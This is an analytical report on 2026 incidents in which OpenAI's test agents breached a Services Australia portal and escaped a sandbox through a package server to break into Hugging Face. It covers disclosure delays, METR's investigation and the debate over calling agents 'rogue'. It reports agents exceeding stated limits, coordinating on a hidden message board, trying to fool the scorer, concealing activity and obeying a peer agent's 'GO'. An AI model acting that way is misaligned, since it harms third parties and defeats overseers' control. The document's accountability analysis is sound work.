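| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
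| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the incident |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

### Who was responsible for the intrusion

The agent's conduct fits the definition of rogue behaviour better than most of the test incidents do. An access block is a limit, and an agent that repeatedly works around one has used the information that the limit exists. The agent also had little reason to mistake a government website for a practice target. Its first few attempts could have been innocent, because agents routinely retry failed requests and a refusal can look like a technical fault, but that does not explain why it wrote files on somebody else's server.

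The public has only summaries of the run, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had told the agent to stay within public sources, and whether the agent had interpreted the blocks as prohibitions or only as obstacles. The agent's full instructions and its output at each block would show both.

OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, so it could not blame anyone else for misusing its product. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports OpenAI's explanation that the breach happened during an evaluation, as the model searched for answers. OpenAI chose to run an agent with reduced safeguards on the live internet, and nobody intervened. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that OpenAI had since begun monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for improper internet use. The company could have foreseen the need for such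 an alarm, since it had deliberately removed other protections.

Services Australia also contributed to the breach, because the agent got in through a flaw in its portal. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. His advice that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites is sound. The flaw is a reason to criticise the agency's security, but it hardly reduces OpenAI's responsibility for sending the agent out.

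### Who was responsible for the late notice

The agent caused none of the delay. OpenAI's security team recorded the incident about 54 days after the intrusion, and OpenAI took another 29 days to send its email, for a total of 83. Australian officials then took nine more days to pass the news from a public mailbox to the Prime Minister's office.

The first period shows the same weakness as Anthropic's three months of unread transcripts. OpenAI found the Medicare incident only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to search billions of old runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, with its own models doing much of the reading. Logs that nobody has the capacity to read are useful to investigators later, but they don't protect anyone while the agent is running.

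The 29-day delay is harder to defend. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. It had also treated the incident as a technical matter to raise with technical staff, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. Neither reason justifies the delay, because OpenAI knew of an exploitable flaw in a government server that Services Australia could not repair until it was told. Anthropic had notified the organisations in its case three days after identifying the incidents, and OpenAI later alerted the government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. In OpenAI's favour, it was dealing with far more cases, and has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents acted in unintended ways.

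An earlier episode bears on Kwon's explanation. According to Fortune (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters had revealed it. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company admitted that its disclosure practices needed to expand and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. The email to Services Australia followed within days. Publicity may have sped it up, though OpenAI may already have been preparing it.

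The Australian government was responsible for most of the final nine days of delay. Services Australia took a day and a half to open the email and four more days to confirm the flaw, which is normal for a report from a public mailbox. But OpenAI could have avoided much of this delay by calling a senior official. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the company notified the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", Kobie (2026) reported on 24 September in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

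### What the inquiry has done since

Parliament had set up its committee on AI in August, before the government knew about the breach. At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologised and said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of such incidents. Anthropic said it would too, and that it had searched its records and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems.

Six days later the committee sent Albanese a letter with its early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also called for an immediate review of how the government protects its own data. AAP's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports a dispute over accusations that the government had vetted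 the letter.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review by its own agencies. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The government also announced a dedicated AI safety regulator with the power to impose penalties. It kept the review's findings private, and Albanese cited national security as the reason (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The public can see what the agencies want to change, but not how they divided responsibility for the intrusion or the delay.

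The committee has since released its final report. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the committee's 46 recommendations, which do not change the law by themselves. They include clear deadlines for reporting incidents and "employee-like access" to AI laboratories for evaluators.

One of the committee's recommendations, which bears directly on the late notice, would stop regulators from using information in certain compulsory reports to penalise the company that made them. Regulators could still investigate independently. This could shield a careless developer. But without OpenAI's email, Services Australia might never have learned of the flaw, and a company that expects a fine for reporting an intrusion has a strong reason to delay its report while it collects more facts. The protection makes most sense if it covers the intrusion but not the delay,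 so that a company is always better off reporting promptly.

So far OpenAI has answered for the Medicare case with an apology, public testimony and changes to its monitoring. According to HeadTopics, the agent broke no current law when it accessed the data, but no investigation appears to have tested this. The Australian Federal Police told the committee that it had not opened one, because it had received no formal report of a crime.

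## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while searching its records after a much larger break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the platform, ran their own commands on dozens of its servers, took passwords and keys for its internal systems, and copied four private collections of code. They got in by combining previously unknown software flaws with login details that other people had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI had set the agents practice exercises to solve inside its own network, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

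Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report on the events and its staff's response, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focused on the agents. METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, as in the Medicare case, so it made most of the decisions that mattered.

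### The conditions that people had set

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, the agent has to retrieve a flag by exploiting a known weakness in a piece of software. According to METR, the instructions clearly limited the agent to the specified weakness and warned that any other route would count as a failure.

OpenAI switched off the cyber filters, as is common in tests of a model's full ability. It also ran the test without other protections that its products have, including standing instructions to stay within bounds, a second model that reviews risky actions, and automated monitoring of the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The purpose of the test justifies removing the filters but not the monitoring, since a model can show its full ability while being monitored.

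The agents' sandboxes had no internet connection of their own, but OpenAI let the agents install software through a package server that did. The server stored copies of public software and downloaded more on request. Many agents used the same credential for it, and it did not keep their activity separate, so agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another could leave traces that all of them could read. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential on 5 and 6 July, before it started the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the credential helps to explain the earlier trouble on the server but not the attack.

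Some of the tasks were also unintentionally impossible, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is serious enough to exploit. METR cites ExploitGym's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent. Both figures may be right, because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however it was obtained, so a model could "solve" an impossible task by another route. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents later discussed with one another.

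For this test, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, let some run for days and allowed some far more reasoning than its products do. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

Most of these parts worked as designed. The model kept trying, the package server supplied software, and there were no filters to interfere. But the sandbox, which was meant to contain the agents, failed because flaws in the package server let them exceed their permissions and reach the internet. In the Mars Polar Lander case, by contrast, the components met their own specifications.

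### Who knew what, from May to July

Agents had begun to misuse the package server two months before the attack. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not access. The agent tried to reach the internet through the server and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking if anyone could upload a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

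| Date, 2026 | What the agents did | Who at OpenAI knew | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left messages for one another on the package server | Nobody, as far as the published accounts show | Nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | An internal team, which noticed messages and forbidden internet access at about this time | No action reported |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server and searched the network for openings | On-call responders, after an automatic alert | Advised that the run need not stop |
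| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Incident responders, who discovered the administrator control | Shut the server down and withdrew the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | Made a few failed attempts to reach outside sites | Leaders of the response knew about the takeover but did not grasp the messaging | Rebuilt the server, blocked the known routes and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Regained internet access, built a new message board and found Hugging Face logins | Nobody | Nothing |
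| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody; Hugging Face noticed and shut them out | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research network | Security staff, after an automatic alert | Stopped the tests and traced the link to Hugging Face |

The alert of 27 June was the clearest early chance to intervene. The responders had some reason to hesitate, because they had traced the alert to a cyberattack test, and such tests naturally set off security alarms. But they had also found agents using the server to exchange messages and to move into the network, neither of which was part of the test. OpenAI does not explain why they advised against stopping the run. Its later reforms, which define who can stop a run and when, suggest that the responders had no clear rule to follow.

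By 5 July the evidence was much stronger. Responders had found an unauthorised account on the server and signs that somebody had full control of it. They treated this mainly as a break-in through a faulty product. They closed the flaw, reported it to JFrog, the company that makes the server software, and rebuilt the server. Rebuilding it also erased the message board, though that was not the purpose.

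The internal team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, and the on-call responders had seen it in June. Yet OpenAI reports that the leaders of this response were unaware in July of the message board or its significance. Nobody was in charge of the whole process, as with the Titan rocket's satellite.

Even so, the leaders knew enough to make the restart on 7 July hard to defend. Agents in this test had already taken over the server between them and the internet. OpenAI blocked the routes they had used but left the server within their reach. The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC that evening, and OpenAI's log shows agents on the internet again six minutes after midnight. Although OpenAI stresses that the flaws the agents used next were previously unknown, the leaders could have foreseen that agents which had found one flaw in June would look for another in July.

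OpenAI then failed to notice the attack for a week. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an intruder had been in its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's network, and establishing that OpenAI's agents were the intruder took another day.

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This fairly describes the alert on 19 July, but it gives OpenAI too much credit for discovering the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face had detected and stopped six days before that alert.

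### What the agents showed they knew

METR counts about 1,200 agents that communicated on the new message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents then looked for a way to fool this check. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping that its servers held records of earlier tests.

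METR analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and finding solutions or records was for roughly 30 per cent. An AI model assigned these labels and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

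OpenAI initially said that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. Its later summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), still treats the search for solutions as a primary driver, but acknowledges that many agents already had the correct flag and continued because of the scorer. This affects the remedy, because keeping answers off the internet will not deter an agent that already has the answer and is looking for information about the scorer.

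The agents expected a check that was not in OpenAI's version of the test, which scored only the flag. They could have received full marks by submitting what they had on the first night, so the attack did not raise their scores.

The agents' output also shows that they recognised the limit. METR quotes one agent as noting that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it." METR found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

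This is much better evidence than the confessions of the Cursor and Replit agents, because the models produced it before they acted and without an angry owner questioning them. An innocent explanation is also less plausible here than in Anthropic's incidents. Mythos 5 had concluded that its real targets were part of a simulation, whereas one of OpenAI's agents described its target as a third party and the attack as "arguably unauthorized".

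The conduct therefore meets both parts of the definition of rogue behaviour, since the agents broke their instructions and exceeded a limit that at least some of them had stated. The BBC headline quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, that OpenAI's AI "went rogue", was accurate but incomplete. It is unknown how many of the 700 agents recognised the limit, because METR looked for statements recognising it in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts.

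OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated before running commands on Hugging Face's systems because the user had not asked for an attack on an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no authority over it. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* made a similar mistake when they obeyed people who did not own them.

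A few agents showed more restraint. One described the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but refrained from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers. A third asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private data set, and dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The models could identify a limit and sometimes keep to it, but they did so selectively. The agent that objected to the email was itself using a system that agents had broken into.

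No agent tried to alert a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their task, while others noted that they had no obvious way to report, though OpenAI could have given them one. Some agents also concealed or tried to conceal their activity, mostly from the automated scorer rather than from people.

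### How much METR could establish

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. Almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit also did not include assessing OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the warnings or its planned repairs. The account of who knew what therefore comes only from OpenAI.

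OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, so METR paraphrased other passages. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

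Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators had to give most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, which may have made their conduct look more innocent. METR found no deliberate deception by the model but could not rule it out.

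These problems do not seriously threaten the main findings. The message board shows that large numbers of agents communicated, and Hugging Face independently confirmed the intrusion. The investigators also matched a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their final collection covered more than 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The findings about motives are weaker, because they depend on how one model interpreted another's reasoning.

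The history of that collection is a good argument for giving investigators more access. OpenAI first supplied about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more. A later check suggested that these contained only around 30 per cent of the activity. If METR had stopped after its second visit, it would have based its report on the minority of the evidence that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back and giving them far more, but it could have chosen not to.

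In a post on 28 July, METR had described what an independent investigation of a model's behaviour could cover after an incident. Its agreement with OpenAI left out three of these subjects: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Studying the last of these, the root cause, would require training records and probably the model itself. METR had no access to the model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. By comparison, the NTSB's 20-month investigation of the Uber crash covered the company's management as well as its software.

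### What training had rewarded

The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI for an explanation of the root cause. The company puts much of the blame on reward hacking, which is getting a high score on a task in a way that its setters did not intend. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model many tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts the model to repeat whatever scored well. If the model scores well by cheating and nobody notices, the adjustment makes it more likely to cheat again.

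OpenAI found examples of agents probing for workarounds in the training that contributed to the research model. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. Another had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool for it. It gave itself administrator rights over the machine and changed the time. This kind of probing became more common during one training run, particularly when the expected tools were missing or broken.

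Broken tasks thus contributed to the harm both in training, where they gave the model opportunities to learn that forcing its way past an obstacle is rewarded, and in ExploitGym, where they gave it many more obstacles. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks but cannot catch them all at this scale. That is believable, but a developer that knows some tasks are impossible can also reward an agent for reporting the fault and stopping. OpenAI announced after the incident that it was expanding this kind of training.

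Reward hacking does not explain everything the agents did. METR describes several that gave up or endangered their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Another agent told one of them to go ahead with a risky experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", the permanent loss of its task, and it decided to go ahead. An agent that pursued only its own score would have had no reason to do this. OpenAI suggests that this behaviour came from training its models to work in teams, where helping another agent is usually useful. This is plausible, but METR was not asked to test it.

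OpenAI trained the research model in May and June, when agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet through the leaking package server. According to the company's records, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply during one of the training runs. The training environment, which should have prevented this behaviour, may have taught it to the model.

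### Alignment or containment?

OpenAI concludes that both alignment and security failed. It identifies misalignment in the models, missing safeguards around its internal tests and weaknesses in how staff passed on early warnings. One way to weigh the two failures is to change one at a time.

Suppose first that the agents were the same but the containment was sound. Each agent would have had its own stock of software, on a server with no connection to the internet or to other agents. Those with impossible tasks would have searched for a way out, used up their allowance and failed. Hugging Face would have been safe, and OpenAI would have had a useful record of models trying to escape. The main difficulty is that these agents were good at finding unknown flaws, so OpenAI could not have trusted any single barrier completely. But it did not need a perfect barrier to do better than it did on 7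 July. After the incident, OpenAI removed the package server from this environment.

If OpenAI had set up sound containment in the spring, the model would not have trained with an open message board, so the agents might also have turned out differently. The security failure may therefore have caused part of the alignment failure.

Monitoring might have prevented the break-in even with the leaking server. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day beforehand. That estimate is probably favourable, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the same incident. An alert also helps only if the staff who receive it stop the run, and on 27 June they let it continue.

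If the environment had been the same but every agent had stopped at the limit, there would again have been no attack. The agents would have reported that some tasks were impossible, and the flaws in the package server would have remained until somebody else found them. This would have been the better result in one respect, because agents that respect limits are safer everywhere, including on customers' computers that have no sandbox.

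But it would be hard to get every agent to obey the limit. If each of 20,000 agents had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignoring it, about 20 would still do so. One agent found both the Hugging Face logins and the first way to extract secrets from the company's servers, so a few agents might have been enough to start the attack, although they would probably have achieved less. The actual attack went ahead even though some agents refused to take part.

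OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the standing instructions and software used in its products can reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI already had these measures, which makes their absence from the test harder to justify. Even with them, a run with tens of thousands of agents would still need a sandbox.

Either change would have prevented this attack, so OpenAI is right that both failures contributed. But the flaw in the test environment reflects worse on its decisions than the models' behaviour does. The company tests models for dangerous abilities because it does not know how they will behave, and a test environment that depends on their good behaviour defeats that purpose. By July it also had direct evidence that they would misbehave. Nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably stops at every limit,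 but OpenAI could have kept the server out of the agents' reach or delayed the restart.

Training may become more important than containment in the future. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough as models improve, and that developers must fix how they train models, which they do not know how to do. The incident supports the claim about safeguards, since the agents found new routes as soon as OpenAI had blocked the old ones. But it does not show that containment is futile, because OpenAI had not yet tried several basic measures.

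The technical report also attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This is unconvincing for July, because ExploitGym's makers had warned that some tasks might be impossible, OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, and its staff had seen the messages twice. No one both knew all three facts and had the authority to act on them.

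### Who answered for the break-in

OpenAI accepted responsibility more fully than most of the companies in earlier cases, and did not shift it to the agents. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later. It investigated the incident itself and had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check its key findings. It also gave METR access and published a detailed list of the warnings it had missed. On 25 July it stopped all use of the research model, and it paused some training of its newest models, at what it called significant cost.

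Other organisations had smaller shares of the responsibility. Hugging Face and JFrog had flaws in their software, and ExploitGym's makers had published tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. These problems helped the attack succeed, but none of these organisations had started the agents or could see what they were doing. Hugging Face also detected and stopped the intruder before OpenAI knew about it.

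Within OpenAI, whoever advised on 27 June that the run could continue would be most exposed to blame. Blaming that on-call employee would make them a moral crumple zone, since others had chosen the environment, omitted the monitoring and later approved the restart with better evidence. OpenAI has not singled this person out. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The responders in June confirmed that the activity was real, so a similar alert today should lead to a pause.

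OpenAI comes slightly closer to admitting fault in its summary than in the technical report published the same day. According to the technical report, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", where the summary has "should have".

Lawsuits followed, but the bodies that had examined OpenAI's conduct by the end of August had limited power over the company. METR could publish findings but not impose consequences, and it had agreed not to assess OpenAI's decisions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can review those decisions, but it belongs to the same organisation. OpenAI was still examining how its staff had handled the warnings when it published its report. The report does not identify who approved the restart on 7 July or establish whether that person knew about the alert ten days earlier.

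## What calling an agent rogue does to blame

Most people learned about the incidents of 2026 from headlines and short news reports, many of which made an AI agent the subject of the sentence. The New York Times, for example, described the attack on Hugging Face as "A.I. bots going rogue and independently spearheading a cyberattack", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026). That phrase leaves out OpenAI. It would be just as accurate to say that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents without its usual monitoring, and hundreds of them broke into another company.

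Critics think the word "rogue" excuses the companies, while its defenders think it identifies a fault in the models that would remain even if the companies tightened every permission. The two sides disagree partly about what the agents did and partly about how readers assign blame, which psychologists have studied experimentally.

### How the press and the companies worded it

In March, an opinion article in Fortune (2026) announced that "Rogue AI is no longer hypothetical". It listed three incidents, each with an agent as the actor: one attacked Scott Shambaugh, another deleted a Meta researcher's emails, and a third diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The article described the email agent as ignoring the commands of the researcher, Summer Yue, which suggests disobedience. But according to Huang's article *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, the agent's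 memory system had already dropped Yue's instruction to wait for approval.

Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*, a Nigerian newspaper's guide to the subject, claims that none of the year's main breaches included "the input of any human". But its own list attributes two of them to misconfigured test environments, which someone had set up.

Other writers blamed the companies directly. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* calls for prosecutors to test the computer-crime laws against AI companies. Yet its account of the break-ins still has OpenAI's models circumventing the controls and Google's Gemini program hacking three companies. The *War Games* essay, written to attack the word "rogue", also has Anthropic's Claude hacking other companies' systems. It is hard to describe the events differently, because no employee sent the commands.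 But "OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face" at least names the company whose agents they were, which "A.I. bots going rogue" leaves out.

The companies used the word "rogue" less than their critics suggest. TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026) claims that the companies responsible often labelled their escaped models rogue, but it quotes none of them doing so. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, used the word, but about an agent that his company had neither made nor deployed. OpenAI blamed misalignment, missing safeguards and poor communication among staff in its August report.

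The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has also called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and "for the world". That phrase is arguably more flattering to the company than "rogue", because it presents OpenAI as one of those warned, even though OpenAI ran the test that caused the harm.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of how the press worded these incidents, so the examples show the range of wording but not which kind was most common or whether it changed after critics objected. Writers described AI systems as if they act on their own before these incidents, and companies also do it when their products do well. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) cites a Google blog post claiming that its Gemini model "can understand, explain and generate high-quality code". The paper adds that earlier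 research on language found that readers tend to see a nonhuman thing as a cause when a writer makes it the subject of such a verb.

### What the critics object to

Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, is mainly concerned with responsibility. He argues that words that make software sound human, including "escape" and "hallucinate", suit AI companies because people who believe that agents act autonomously stop asking who built them. He also quotes Kate Crawford, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, who calls the result "accountability laundering". She says the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each say that nobody knows yet which of them is responsible.

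Desai, a scholar of technology law and ethics, is more concerned with control. His essay *War Games* argues that headlines about rogue agents give the impression that the companies could have done little to stop them. The title refers to a 1983 film in which a teenager starts what he thinks is a computer game on a military machine that can launch nuclear missiles. Desai uses the film to illustrate a problem computer scientists have recognised for decades, which is that software with a fixed objective will try any route to it that nobody has ruled out. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a similar point in Scientific American: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

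Bernard Montel, an executive at the security company Tenable, tells TechRadar that calling an agent "rogue" gives companies a scapegoat and draws attention away from permissions and network barriers. His industry sells such protections, but Replit, Railway and Amazon all made changes of this kind after their incidents.

According to The Indian Express, the Cambridge researcher Eryk Salvaggio makes the narrower objection that words such as "rogue", "scheming" and "deceptive" can imply an intention that the behaviour does not establish. This is a good reason to avoid "rogue" for the PocketOS deletion, where the only evidence that the agent knew it was breaking a rule is a confession it produced afterwards.

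Some critics overstate their case, however, by claiming that the agents only did what people had told them to do. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Ahmed quotes, said this about Anthropic's tests, where it is defensible because Anthropic had told its models to attack and had set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Desai makes the broader claim that nobody should be surprised when software tries every option if its makers have not specified the limits. But the instructions to OpenAI's agents did set limits, ruling out every route except one, and some of the agents had noted before the attack that nobody had authorised it.

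Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* makes the same mistake in trying to reassure readers. It says that researchers who call an agent rogue don't mean that it is disregarding human requests, and compares such agents to a navigation app that sends a driver across a playground because that is the shortest route. The comparison fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because the agent had been told to stay within limits and mentioned this before going beyond them.

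### What the word can identify

"Misconfigured" and "overpermissioned", the critics' alternatives to "rogue", describe the environment. The best argument for keeping "rogue" is that these alternatives do not distinguish a model that stops when it reaches a limit from one that looks for a way around it.

Sound containment would have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI would still have had a model that tended to force its way past obstacles. Its engineers would need a word such as "rogue" for that tendency. An engineer who blamed only the network might fix it and then release the model to customers. The case for the word is weaker in the PocketOS incident, where there is no strong evidence that the model had any fault beyond poor judgement.

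Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, goes much further in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*. He says that some agents are better understood as entities than as tools, and that many may come to act with nobody able to control them or answer for them. He compares living with them to domesticating animals. The MJ Rathbun case shows how hard it can be for a victim to find the person responsible for an agent. But that agent had an operator who could shut it down and eventually did, so the case is weak evidence of agents that nobody can control.

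Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who had been sceptical that AI would escape human control, take a position between these views. The Indian Express reports that they revised some of their assumptions after the incidents. Companies had applied basic controls less well than the two had expected, and agents had become better at exploiting weak environments. But they point out that the agents were still trying to complete tasks people had given them, that people could still intervene, and that the agents showed little sign of having lasting goals of their own.

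That assessment helps explain why the two sides misunderstand each other. "Rogue" can mean disobedient or pursuing one's own agenda. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence of disobedience but poor evidence of an independent agenda, even though some agents gave up their own chances of passing to help the others. Readers who take "rogue" to mean that the agents had their own agenda are inferring more than METR found.

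### Who made the model that way?

When an agent acts more on its own, its developer does not necessarily have less to do with the harm, because a disposition produced by training is also the developer's work. Both the critics and the headline writers they criticise tend to assume otherwise.

Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* quotes the broadcaster Fareed Zakaria on the Hugging Face attack. AI systems behave as they do, he says, partly "because of the way we have trained them", and OpenAI had trained these models to be persistent, collaborative and resourceful. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded workarounds. Calling the resulting model rogue is therefore a criticism of OpenAI's own product, and the company has more to explain if the description is accurate.

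Calling an agent "rogue" can still shift blame from one company to another when different companies trained the model, deployed it and hosted the systems it damaged. When Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" for the PocketOS deletion, he directed attention to the customer and the companies behind the agent, and away from Railway's own API. Anthropic, which develops and sells models, described the intrusions during its own tests as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Both descriptions may be sincere, but each suited the company that gave it. Hosts and deployers generally have reason to prefer "rogue", while developers have reason to prefer "misconfigured". OpenAI had filled every role in the Hugging Face test, so neither word would have moved much blame outside the company, which may have made it easier for OpenAI to admit to both failures.

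Calling an agent a tool doesn't guarantee accountability either. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, told The Indian Express that companies present a system as autonomous and surprising, and themselves as its worried guardians, when the harm is spectacular, but call it only a tool that some operator misused when the harm is mundane. Amazon's response to the Kiro outage closely fits the second description, since the company compared the agent to any other developer tool and blamed the engineer. OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face attack fits the first only in part, because the company also published a long list of its own mistakes.

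Calling an agent rogue would sometimes be a fair excuse, at least in part. Developers can't fully predict what training will produce. Joseph says people often describe training as more like steering the growth of an organism than deliberate construction. If a model attacked someone after its developer had tested it thoroughly, found no sign of trouble and contained it sensibly, the developer would deserve much less blame than one that had ignored warnings. By July, OpenAI had seen its agents misuse the package server several times, so it could not claim this excuse.

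Banks use a similar term, "rogue trader", for people. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 because one of its traders, Nick Leeson, had hidden enormous losses on unauthorised bets. The term described him accurately, but he could hide the losses because Barings had let him run both the trading desk and the office that recorded its trades, and investigators criticised his managers too. Leeson went to prison, whereas an AI agent cannot take a share of the punishment, so the organisations around a rogue agent should, if anything, bear more blame than those around a rogue employee.

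### When people read about an agent instead of a tool

This reasoning helps only if readers follow it, and they might not. *Rethinking personhood and agency* describes how people who attribute too much agency to an AI system may excuse a harmful outcome by saying that "the system decided". The closest experiments varied how human or how independent an AI system sounded and measured whom people held responsible, though they did not use the word "rogue".

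*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) begins with a computer-generated portrait that sold at Christie's for $432,500 in 2018. Christie's and much of the press credited the algorithm, although a Paris art collective had chosen, printed and sold the picture, apparently using code that a 19-year-old programmer had put online. In the main experiment, about 320 people recruited online read a story about how such a picture was made. One version presented the AI as an artist's tool, and the other presented it as an artist acting independently.

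Readers of the independent version gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. The paper doesn't report effect sizes, but its test statistics correspond to differences of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small to moderate. The effect was larger when participants divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the people involved. The artist's amount fell by about 0.6 standard deviations and the technologist's rose by about 0.5.

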